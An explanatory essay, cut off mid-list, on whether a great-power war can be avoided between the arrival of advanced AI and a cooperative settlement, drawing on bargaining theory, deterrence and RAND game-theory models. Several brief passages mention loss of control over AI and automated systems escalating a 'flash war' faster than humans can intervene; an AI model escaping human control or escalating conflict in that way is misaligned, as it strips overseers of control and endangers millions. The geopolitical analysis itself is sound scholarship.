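# Whether humanity can avoid a large war between the arrival of advanced AI and a stable cooperative settlement

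## The question and the concepts it needs

Advanced artificial intelligence could shift military and economic power between states within a few years. Scholars of international relations have treated such shifts as a cause of war since Thucydides, the Greek historian who traced the war between Athens and Sparta to Athens's growing strength. Some writers on AI think it could also end war between great powers, because AI systems might monitor and enforce agreements that rival governments have never trusted each other to keep. If both groups are right, the period between the shift in power and the agreements will be dangerous. The question is whether humanity can get through that period without a large war.

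An exchange on LessWrong, a web forum where people argue about AI and its risks, summarizes the dispute. *Freeing Thucydides*, a 2026 post whose author calls it speculative, predicts that competition between states will end either with one actor outgrowing and dominating the rest, or with rivals negotiating a settlement and relying on AI to enforce it. A commenter objected that the post skips the obvious alternative, in which the stakes rise until nobody can tolerate the chance of losing and "the situation ends in fire". The replies also raise the question of whether AI will improve coordination faster than it increases the risk that one actor takes everything. The timing matters because, for example, an AI that could enforce a treaty in 2040 would come too late to prevent a war in 2033.

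### The interim period and its two ends

Large-scale conflict means a war between major powers, or any war that could kill millions of people. Open fighting between the United States and China over Taiwan would count, as would a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. Espionage, sabotage and cyberattacks would not count, though any of them might lead to such a war.

A settlement is a stable cooperative arrangement that removes the major powers' reasons and means to fight each other. The arms-control treaties of the Cold War would not qualify, because they capped arsenals but left both sides able to destroy each other.

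The interim period runs from the arrival of AI that visibly shifts power among states to a settlement. Governments may disagree about when it starts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Assessments of what it can do are also often wrong, so two governments could look at the same systems and disagree about whether the balance of power between them has changed.

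Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work; Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. The interim period could begin before either exists, because weaker systems could tilt a military balance. But most of the argument about war concerns a contest to reach AGI or superintelligence first. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the research institute RAND, predicts that this contest will intensify, especially between the United States and China.

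The racers hope for or fear a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead so large that no rival or coalition could resist its holder. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that the holder must be able to sustain the position indefinitely. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, observes that dominating a rival is harder than destroying it. Russia could destroy most American cities today but cannot dictate American policy.

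Patell and Guest think it far from clear that such an advantage is possible, because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. They still worry that a government that expects a rival to gain the power to end its existence might attack first, whether or not the rival could ever have gained that power.

### Rivals without a common government

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" narrowly to mean that no government stands above the states. Two companies that sign a contract can take each other to court, and the court can seize the loser's property, but no comparable court can enforce a treaty between two great powers. Rendall and colleagues say that a state with a decisive strategic advantage could turn this anarchy into a hierarchy with itself at the top.

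Under anarchy, each state has to look after its own safety, and the steps it takes often make others less safe. They respond in kind, and all end up with more weapons and no more security. This is the security dilemma, and it can arise even when no state is an aggressor. Suppose a state builds a missile shield only to protect its cities. Its rival sees that the shield could also stop a retaliatory strike, so it builds more missiles, which the first state takes as proof that it needed the shield. Disarming unilaterally does not solve the problem, because neighbours who promise not to exploit the weakness can break the promise later.

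The rival in this example fears for its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Submarines and mobile launchers provide it, since an attacker can hardly find them all at once. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the logic into an equation. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it fails to, and I the cost of attacking. A first strike then pays only if the prize is worth more than

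$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

This threshold is sensitive to the chance of success. With invented values of I = 1 and D = 1,000, the prize would have to exceed 112 at a 90% chance of success, but only 11 at a 99% chance. The direction of the effect is plausible even though governments don't decide on nuclear war by solving equations. A technology that helped one side find submarines could weaken deterrence well before it made a disarming strike certain to work.

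Fear of a rival can lead a state to start a preventive or a pre-emptive war. It starts a preventive war to stop the rival from becoming stronger later, and a pre-emptive war because it believes the rival is about to attack. Writers on AI sometimes call both kinds pre-emptive.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, another forum post, has a scenario that helps to separate preventive from pre-emptive war. Intelligence chiefs tell their leaders that within three months a rival will have superintelligence and the means to disable their nuclear forces. Nobody is attacking yet, so a strike at that point would start a preventive war. If the chiefs had reported that the rival was fuelling its missiles for launch, the war would be pre-emptive. Pre-emptive pressure arises in a crisis and may pass in days, but a preventive motive can last for as long as one side expects to fall behind, which could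 be most of the interim period.

### Four possible outcomes

Authors divide up the possible endings differently. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* lists three stable ones: a single nation with a decisive strategic advantage, a lasting balance in which no nation has one, and a catastrophe that destroys or disempowers humanity. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, which assumes that the superpowers do not coordinate, lists a winner, a loss of control over AI, and a major-power war. Loss of control is a danger of its own, in which the states' quarrel with each other stops mattering. Among the states themselves, four outcomes remain:

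- **Dominance by one power.** One state gains a decisive strategic advantage and the others submit. This might happen peacefully, or only after a war in which the others try to prevent it.
- **Settlement.** The major powers reach an arrangement that takes away their reasons and means to fight. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* imagines, for example, that the nuclear powers move all frontier AI development into one data-centre complex under joint inspection.
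- **War.** A large-scale conflict begins first. It need not be the end of the story: the same post expects that civilization would recover from a nuclear war after decades or centuries and then face a similar choice again.
- **Continued rivalry.** Nobody wins, nobody settles, and no large war breaks out, as in the Cold War.

People who expect very fast progress tend to doubt that rivalry will last. *Freeing Thucydides* considers long competition implausible, and *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that power cannot keep shifting so dramatically for long, though it allows for a moratorium or a stand-off of a few decades at most. But that is still a long time to avoid a war, since the Cold War lasted little more than four decades. If one country became dominant peacefully, that would avoid the war too, but every other country would be at the mercy of its government, so it would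 not be a cooperative settlement.

### Annual risk and the length of the period

The chance of getting through the interim period without a large war depends on two quantities. One is the annual risk, meaning the chance that a large war begins in a given year, if none has begun before. The other is the number of years. *Survival Strategies* (2008) gives the general rule for anything that faces a danger every year, which is to multiply the yearly chances of survival. If r is the annual risk in each year, then over n years

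$$P(\text{no war}) = (1-r_1)(1-r_2)\cdots(1-r_n)$$

When the risk is the same every year, this becomes (1 − r)ⁿ. The figures below are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Annual risk | Length of the period | Chance of a large war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 years | about 9.5% |
| 3% | 5 years | about 14% |
| 3% | 2 years | about 6% |

A short dangerous period can therefore be safer than a long calm one. With these numbers, the risky period carries less total danger than the twenty quiet years if it ends within about 3.3 years. When the risks are small, the total risk is roughly the annual risk multiplied by the number of years, so halving the length of the period helps about as much as halving the annual risk.

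The risk of war would vary from year to year. A risk of 0.5% a year adds up to a 4.9% chance of war over ten years. If one of the ten is a crisis year with a risk of 5%, the total rises to 9.2%. For risk that changes monthly, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on AI catastrophe, uses a continuous version of the same rule. It adds up the monthly hazards to a total H and takes 1 − e⁻ᴴ as the chance of disaster, so a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives about 11%.

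The formula also shows why continued rivalry is unsafe in the long run. Even a constant risk of 0.5% a year adds up to 39% over a century and passes 50% after about 140 years. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about nuclear deterrence, calling its failure in the long run a statistical near-certainty. The annual risk has to keep falling towards zero, but it can fall gradually. *Survival Strategies* calculates the total risk when the annual risk shrinks by a constant factor. If each year's risk is roughly 60% of the last, all future years together are only as dangerous as 2.5 years at the starting level. With a starting risk of 3% a year, the chance that a large war ever happens is about 7%. A settlement that grew out of partial agreements could therefore be enough, provided that the risk kept falling.

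The table makes moving quickly look attractive, and for part of the danger it is. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains a distinction it credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it, like the risk of an asteroid strike. Step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and moving more slowly does not generally increase it. False alarms between nuclear-armed rivals look like a state risk, since every year brings new chances for one. The temptation to attack before a rival's AI crosses some threshold looks more like a step risk, because the AI crosses that threshold only once, however slowly the rival approaches it.

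Suppose the transition to superintelligence carried a 10% chance of war, however long it took. The annual risk would be about 1% over ten years and about 5% over two, so a faster transition would not lower the total risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) divides the risk of AI catastrophe in the same way, into state risk, which slower research increases, and step risk, which depends on how far the frontier moves.

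*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a serious case for speed. It argues that faster technological progress can raise the danger in each period and still lower the total, partly because society spends less time at each level of technology. But the paper is about technological catastrophe in general, and a rival government may treat speed itself as a threat. If it does, shortening the interim period raises the annual risk within it, so the period's length and its annual risk cannot be set independently. The size of this effect is perhaps the most important unknown in the dispute.

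The pace of AI progress in late 2026 made a short period easier to imagine than it had been a few years earlier. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and that AI coding agents are already crucial to building AI, which may be the first stage of a loop in which AI speeds up its own development. If that loop continues, the largest shifts in power could happen within a few years and leave governments very little time to negotiate. If procurement, production and adoption slow the process, as sceptics expect, rivals would have more time to reach a settlement but also more years in which a war could start.

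## Why states fight, and why fast shifts in power make war likelier

A government that expects to fall behind in AI has a motive to attack, but that motive does not fully explain a war. War kills people and destroys wealth, so if two governments could foresee the result, both would do better to agree to it without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that most familiar explanations, such as anarchy, the security dilemma and the mere fact that one side is rising, give reasons why war might look attractive but don't explain why the two sides could not find a better deal.

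### Why a better bargain nearly always exists

Suppose two states dispute a territory. The stronger would have an 80% chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the territory's value in the fighting. War is then worth 70% of the territory to the stronger state (80 minus 10) and 10% to the weaker one (20 minus 10). Any peaceful split that gives the stronger state between 70% and 90% leaves both better off than war.

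In general, let p be state A's chance of winning and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs as shares of the prize. Both prefer peace if A's share x lies in the bargaining range:

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, so more destructive wars leave more room for a deal. Relative strength only moves the range up or down. A state with an 80% chance of winning can demand more than a state with a 50% chance, but this advantage alone gives it no more reason to fight.

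The result depends on three assumptions: there is some true probability of victory, the states do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and the prize can be divided. The third looks the weakest, since a throne or a holy site cannot be split. Fearon replies that states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

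Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that an indivisible prize leads to war only when nobody can enforce a deal over it. If the two states in the example cannot divide the territory, they could hold a lottery that gives the stronger state an 80% chance of getting all of it. The lottery is worth 80% of the territory to one and 20% to the other, and both would prefer that to war. But the loser would still have an army and could refuse to hand the territory over. The race to AGI can also look indivisible when only one state arrives first. The winner could still share the income and accept limits on its military use of the technology, but the loser has to believe that it would.

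That leaves private information and commitment problems as the two main ways in which rational states can end up at war.

### Hidden strength

Suppose the weaker state in the example believes it has an even chance of winning. It now expects 40% from a war, while its rival still expects 70%, and no division of the territory can satisfy both. Fearon argues that two rational governments with the same information would agree on the odds, so the disagreement must come from something only one side knows. The better-informed side could tell its rival what it knows, but a weak state would make the same claims as a strong one, so the rival has little reason to believe them.

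A state can also weaken itself by proving its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russian officials held the Japanese army in contempt. Japan could not change their minds by saying that its forces were good, and revealing how it planned to win might have ruined the plan.

Whether bargaining can reliably prevent war depends on what the states are hiding. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of the formal theory, shows that if only the costs of fighting are secret, a mediator could propose a split in proportion to military strength, and both sides would accept it whatever their true costs. If military strength is secret, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong state will fight unless it gets a large share, but if any state could get a large share by claiming to be strong, weak states would bluff. Only a real risk that a tough demand will lead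 to war deters them.

Powell thinks scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually know each other's strength quite well, yet some wars go on for decades. Private information also poorly explains Britain's path to war in 1939, because better information made war more likely. British leaders were unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s, and they decided to fight as they became surer of them. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote of Hitler's demands in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

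These theories identify dangerous conditions but don't predict particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. It compares explaining why one crisis ended in war and another did not to explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Promises that will not hold

Two states can agree completely about their relative strength and still fight. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't build trust between them, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other even once is killed.

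Among states, this problem arises when attacking first greatly improves the odds of winning. Suppose war would cost each side 10% of the value of what they are fighting over. If striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the combined cost, here 20 percentage points, no peaceful split is safe from a surprise attack. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause a war by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. Fearon thinks these advantages more plausibly narrow the range of settlements both sides prefer to war, which makes other disputes harder to resolve.

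He considers preventive motives more common. A rising state would gladly promise to stay moderate in return for being left alone, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and no court will stop it. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, whether or not it expects an invasion. China could therefore have a motive for preventive war even if it were certain that an AI-armed United States would never attack it, and the same holds with the countries reversed.

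A concession can also itself shift power, as when a state gives up high ground it would need in the next war. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave and made them a bigger threat. AI could create a similar trap, because a state that kept the peace by giving up chips or data centres would have less to bargain with next time.

Powell shows that all of these cases share the same mechanism. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the surplus saved by avoiding war. A large shift may be harmless if it is slow enough for each year's concessions to keep up.

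### A worked example of preventive war

A simple version of Fearon's model makes this precise. The prize is worth 1 a year forever. The discount factor d is the value today of receiving 1 next year, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − d), which is 10 when d = 0.9. A war settles ownership for good and reduces the declining state's payoff by c. That state would win a war fought this year with probability p₁ and a war fought in any later year with probability p₂.

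If it fights now, it can expect p₁/(1 − d) − c. If it waits, the most its rival can offer this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year the rival needs to offer only enough to prevent a war, which is p₂/(1 − d) − c, or nothing if war would be worth less than nothing to the declining state. It therefore fights now if

$$\frac{p_1}{1-d} - c \;>\; 1 + d\cdot\max\left(0,\ \frac{p_2}{1-d} - c\right)$$

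With d = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.6, three cases show what matters.

| Cost of war (c) | Later chance of winning (p₂) | Value of fighting now | Best value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | War |
| 1 | 0.6 | 5 | 5.5 | Peace |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

The top two rows differ only in whether power shifts. The bottom row has the same collapse in power as the top one, but the losses from war are too large to make it worthwhile. With p₂ = 0.1, war is worthwhile only if c is below 5, half the total value of the prize. Nuclear weapons may keep c far above that, provided they still deter.

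The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 60% to 10%, as in the top row, but does so in ten yearly steps of five points, war never pays. The choice is close in the first year, when waiting is worth at most 5.05 against 5 for fighting, so the rising state would have to hand over 95% of that year's prize. But a series of such concessions can prevent war during a change in power that would cause one if it happened in a single year.

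A state may fight even if it isn't sure it will decline. Suppose it thinks there is a probability q that its odds of winning will fall to 10% next year, and that otherwise they will stay at 60%. With c = 1, it fights if q is above about 11%, and with c = 4, only if q is above about 44%. When war would do little damage, a modest suspicion about a rival's AI programme could be enough to start one.

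These results depend on strong assumptions:

- Each state acts as a single rational decision-maker, and both know the odds and costs, except in the variation with q.
- The winner keeps the prize for ever, and the loser cannot fight again.
- The power shift happens whatever the two sides agree, so only a war can stop it.
- The rising state cannot pay more than one year's prize in advance, and nobody can enforce its promises about later years.
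- Once stronger, it takes everything it can get without a war.

Assuming that the rising state is greedy may overstate how easily war starts. Under that assumption, with c = 1, a fall in the declining state's chance of winning from 60% to 54% is enough to cause a war. Powell's general condition also covers a more generous rival, which keeps only what it could have won by fighting and leaves the rest. If war would cost that rival 1 as well, the declining state fights only if its later chance of winning drops below about 34%. The collapse to 10% causes a war under either assumption, but smaller shifts are much safer if the rising state shows some restraint.

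### What AI changes

AI looks likely to make both problems worse. Analysts can count tanks from satellite images and estimate a data centre's capacity from its size and power supply, but they cannot see which algorithms it runs or how capable the resulting systems are. Rivals know even less if developers keep their best models for internal use, because there is then no public product to test. Spies inside the leading project could uncover some of this. But the hidden information concerns a state's strength, and according to Baliga and Sjöström, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when states keep that kind of secret. A state with a real breakthrough may also be unable to demonstrate it without showing its rivals what to copy or defend against.

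The commitment problem is probably more serious. A state that breaks a treaty today risks sanctions, lost trade and retaliation because other states can still hurt it. Nobody could punish the holder of a decisive strategic advantage in these ways, so whether it kept its earlier promises would depend entirely on its goodwill. In the worked example, p₂ would fall close to zero, perhaps within a year.

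Other states could tolerate a rival's superintelligence if the leading state could guarantee their independence and a share of the new wealth. Accepting such a deal would be far better for them than a nuclear war. Without the guarantee, the new wealth doesn't solve the problem, because the weaker side can count only on what it can enforce. AI systems might one day enforce such a guarantee, if they were ready in time. Governments may want a share of control as well as income, because many people value power for its own sake.

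Powell describes another way that a long rivalry could lead to war. If deterring an opponent takes heavy military spending every year, a state may expect a war that eliminates the threat to cost less than deterring it indefinitely. An AI arms race that never ended could push governments towards this conclusion even if neither side was pulling ahead.

Transparency would ease the problem of hidden strength, but it could also make preventive war more likely. Fearon points out that preventive war happens partly because the states agree about relative power. Transparency could calm a government that had overestimated its rival's AI, but it could give another government a reason to attack by confirming that its rival was a year from a decisive lead.

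### Would a faster race be safer?

Two contributors to the Perry World House collection disagree about how the speed of the transition to AGI affects the risk of war. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the main danger is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments can't tell how capable their rivals are or where their limits lie. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and faced repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, a faster transition would shorten this period. AGI could then help governments predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, especially if rivals ran their simulations on shared assumptions.

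Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks the main danger is the speed of the competition. Companies and countries under pressure cut corners on safety and security, and he notes that the leading AI companies' own policies allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do. He describes two ways fast progress could lead to war. In a "flash war", automated military systems respond to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before any human can stop it. In the other, a government attacks because it believes a rival's AI will soon neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Brundage calls this war pre-emptive, though it would usually be preventive. He adds that the Cold War powers had years to develop doctrines, hotlines and military contacts, while AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

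They also have different speeds in mind. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so speeding up means shortening a decades-long wait. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Someone could share many of Brundage's worries and still accept a faster programme that leaves a decade for negotiation, but the worked example shows that a jump within a year or two is the most dangerous case.

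Kreps's argument works best for wars that start from misjudgement. She also makes it conditional on key governments being able to observe one another's progress, for example through published tests and estimates of computing power, and she admits that a state may lose by opening up while its rival stays secret. Speed does not create that openness. The collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make it less likely, which seems plausible, because a racing state has more to lose by revealing its methods. Even perfect openness would not solve the commitment problem. On the theory alone, Brundage has the better case about a sudden shift in power, but Kreps is right that prolonging the uncertainty has a downside.

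### Formal models of a race between the United States and China

RAND has published two game-theory analyses of the AI race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that two identical countries each choose once, at the same time, whether to hold a baseline pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with a probability x of less than half. Any acceleration imposes a shared cost, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

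The outcome then depends on whether the expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), exceeds the shared cost. The payoffs below use invented values of A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, so that gain is 12.

| Choices | Shared cost of 8 | Shared cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates alone | 74 for the racer, 50 for the other | 62 for the racer, 38 for the other |
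| Both accelerate | 62 each | 50 each |

With a shared loss of 8, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 62 when they could have had 70. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a loss of 20, each country prefers restraint if it expects its rival to show restraint, but will accelerate if it expects its rival to. This is a coordination game, and mutual restraint is stable only if each side is confident that the other will also hold back, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

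They also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Repetition often makes cooperation possible, because countries can punish cheating in later rounds. Here the arrival of AGI ends the game, so the threat of punishment weakens as AGI gets closer. In the version with a cost of 8, suppose each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable if its payoff per round before then is at least about 0.44 higher than the payoff from accelerating alone. At a 50% chance, the difference has to be at least 4. Agreements to slow down would therefore be easier to keep if governments made them early.

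This model explains racing better than it explains war, because neither country can attack the other and the danger of great-power conflict appears only as part of the harm both countries share. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that real governments may have private information, interpret the same evidence differently, move at different times and face different payoffs.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes hostile action. The United States and China would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but in Root's basic game the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons" produced by AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play can support restraint in the other RAND paper, but in Root's it worsens competition.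 Both papers find a possible way out if the risks of AI itself, such as misuse or misalignment, become large enough for the two countries to share an interest in avoiding them.

Neither paper measures how large those risks seem to governments. The models can show which beliefs would lead to cooperation, but not whether leaders in Washington or Beijing hold them.

### What rational-actor models omit

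Leaders decide whether states go to war, and they may not bear the losses from the wars they start. Fearon sets this aside in his theory but considers it very important in practice. In the worked example, a war in which the country loses 6 is not worth fighting, but a ruler who personally loses only 1, because soldiers and civilians bear the rest, would fight it. A ruler who expects to lose office or die in a nuclear exchange may instead be more cautious than the national interest requires.

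Honour and ideology can remove the bargaining range. Baliga and Sjöström cite the argument that pride can make any compromise unacceptable, so that even a lottery would not help. An agreement to put frontier AI under joint control might make every citizen richer and still fail because one government saw it as a humiliation. Such feelings could grow stronger if rapid change makes people feel unsafe and they turn to national identity for reassurance.

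Misperception may matter most with a technology as new as advanced AI. Fearon notes that military analysts in different countries can reach different conclusions about new weapons because the world is complicated. His theory excludes such disagreements, since fully rational people with the same information would agree, but they seem very likely with advanced AI. No government has used AGI in a war, and advisers may have only months to work out how a new system changes the military balance. Some leaders would refuse on moral grounds to start a nuclear war even if their advisers said their country would gain from it, but others might start a war because their advisers had mistaken an impressive demonstration for a decisive lead.

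## Whether nuclear weapons would still deter, and whether states would attack to stop a rival

Nuclear weapons may make war too destructive for a declining state to start, even when power shifts suddenly. As long as AI could not neutralize these weapons, a state that fell behind in AI could still defend its independence and would have less reason to attack. A sudden shift in power would become far more dangerous if AI could neutralize them, and leaders may have to judge whether it can before anyone is able to test it.

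### Three ways to disarm a nuclear power

People who expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence usually have one of these methods in mind:

- **Finding the launchers.** AI could combine data from satellites, undersea microphones and other sensors, a task known as sensor fusion, to track every submarine and mobile launcher at once and guide a disarming strike.
- **Missile defence.** AI could help to design and run a shield that intercepts nearly every missile, so that the enemy could launch but do little damage.
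- **Cyberattack.** AI could break into the system that carries the order to launch, or disable the weapons themselves.

Any of these would have to work almost perfectly. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) observes that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so.

### The case that the deterrent would survive

James Fearon, whose bargaining theory explains how rational states can end up at war, thinks AI is unlikely to make any of these methods reliable. His chapter in the Perry World House collection, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, gives North Korea as an example of a weak state that nuclear weapons keep secure. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 2% of China's and a tiny economy, yet its weapons protect it well against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads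 but has not been able to make North Korea stop building its own. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let one state conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

A disarming strike would be a single operation with thousands of uncertain steps. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. Its sensors, missiles, software and people would all have to perform as planned, and it could not rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy. Fearon therefore doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

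Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has to destroy 100 launchers and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 99%, it would need a 99.99% chance against each launcher. In practice the chances would be linked, since one fault in the attacker's software could spare dozens of launchers and one successful intrusion could disable dozens. But the attacker could not measure in advance how closely they were linked.

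An attacker that is unsure of its odds also needs a larger prize to justify a strike. In the earlier example, the attacker loses 1,000 if it suffers retaliation and 1 from the attack itself, so a strike with a known 99% chance of success is worthwhile if the prize is worth more than 11. Suppose the attacker instead thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 99% or 50%. The average chance is then 74.5%, and the prize would have to be worth about 344.

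Fearon relies partly on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) examines whether AI could make a disarming strike possible. According to Fearon, Geist draws on theoretical computer science. Some problems grow so fast as objects are added that no physically possible computer could solve them, and Geist thinks the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike is one of them. There are 3.6 million ways to match ten sensor readings to ten vehicles, and over two billion billion ways to match twenty to twenty. Good software does not check every match, so these numbers alone are weak evidence that the problem is unsolvable. But the defender can keep making it harder by adding decoys, and missing information limits any computer. Approximate answers are good enough for most hard problems, but here one would leave some launchers intact.

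Randomness also protects the defender. If a commander chooses a submarine's patrol route by flipping a coin in private, even a very intelligent AI cannot predict the route, because it lacks the information. It might still detect the submarine once it has sailed. Fearon notes that if the oceans became transparent, the nuclear powers could put submarines in lakes, such as Lake Superior in North America, Lake Baikal in Russia and Lake Qinghai in China.

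Cyberattacks look easier, but Fearon expects their effects to be temporary. An intruder that silenced a command system would still have to attack physically or overthrow the government before the defenders recovered. States can also isolate their command networks from the internet more thoroughly than they do now, and use printed tables of random codes for messages that must go by radio. Damage to the weapons themselves could last longer.

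Missile defences have to cope with decoys and with hypersonic and orbital weapons that change course unpredictably. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb delivered another way. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of worries about American missile defences.

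Some of these countermeasures would create new dangers. A missile that needs no contact after launch is safe from interference, but its owner cannot call it back. A government that discovered a rival's nuclear bomb hidden in one of its cities would probably take it as preparation for an attack. Fearon accepts that an arms race to restore deterrence could be dangerous as well as expensive, even if deterrence survived.

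Secure nuclear forces would not prevent every large war either. They protect a country's own territory best, but a war between the United States and China might begin over Taiwan. Fearon thinks better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in such a war. He compares an intense conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear escalation and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. He guesses that AI will favour defenders in conventional fighting, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross ground. That would help prevent wars of conquest, but only if would-be attackers recognized it.

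### What a superintelligence might do

Rendall and colleagues think people may be unable to judge what a superintelligence could do. They write that guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. A gorilla might prepare for an opponent with stronger arms and never think of a rifle. If the comparison is right, having countermeasures to known methods is little evidence that a nuclear power could withstand methods nobody has imagined.

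Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He replies that if a superintelligence can do anything physics allows, no countermeasure is ever good enough, and the only rational policy would be to destroy AI research everywhere at once. Even racing for the technology would not make sense, because no country could trust its own leaders with such power.

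Fearon suggests that any intelligence would face some limits. It could not predict next week's lottery numbers or whether it will rain in Beijing on a particular day next year. It would also need factories, production lines and trained people to turn a brilliant weapon design into a working force. He makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, which he considers fanciful, and adds that nuclear vulnerability might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

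The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to be certain, but it does not show that a disarming strike is likely. A more concrete worry is that governments may not have enough time for countermeasures. A government might isolate a command network within months, but building new submarines could take many years. If a rival used AI to do decades of weapons research and production in a few years, a slow government could be vulnerable for a while even though effective countermeasures existed. Fearon's case is weakest if the transition is very fast, which is also when states have the strongest motive for preventive war.

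*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judges that it would be very difficult, possibly even for an early superintelligence, to neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival notices and intervenes. That makes a disarming strike less likely to succeed, but the rival's intervention could itself start a war.

### Fear of an attack that could not succeed

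Uncertainty about whether a disarming strike would work should discourage a government from launching one, since it needs to be almost sure of success. But that uncertainty does not reassure the potential victim, which may find even a 5% chance of success intolerable. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in his chapter of the Perry World House collection that stability depends less on how close AGI is, or on what would follow, than on what leaders believe about both. Fearon's technical arguments can therefore help keep the peace only if leaders accept them.

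Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely, because few leaders would see enough to gain. He is more worried about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. Rendall and colleagues likewise argue that groundless worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack.

Outside a crisis, a frightened government would be more likely to attack a rival's AI programme than its nuclear forces. Mueller lists data centres, chip factories, power supplies, AI models, researchers and investors as possible targets. The methods range from missile strikes and assassination to cyberattacks and quiet sabotage. Most such attacks would be preventive rather than pre-emptive.

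### What would make leaders attack

RAND has studied this question in most detail. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes the later RAND edition of the study in his newsletter. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, it identifies four variables that matter most:

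- what kind of shift in power leaders expect, including how large, fast and lasting it will be
- how well the available forms of attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

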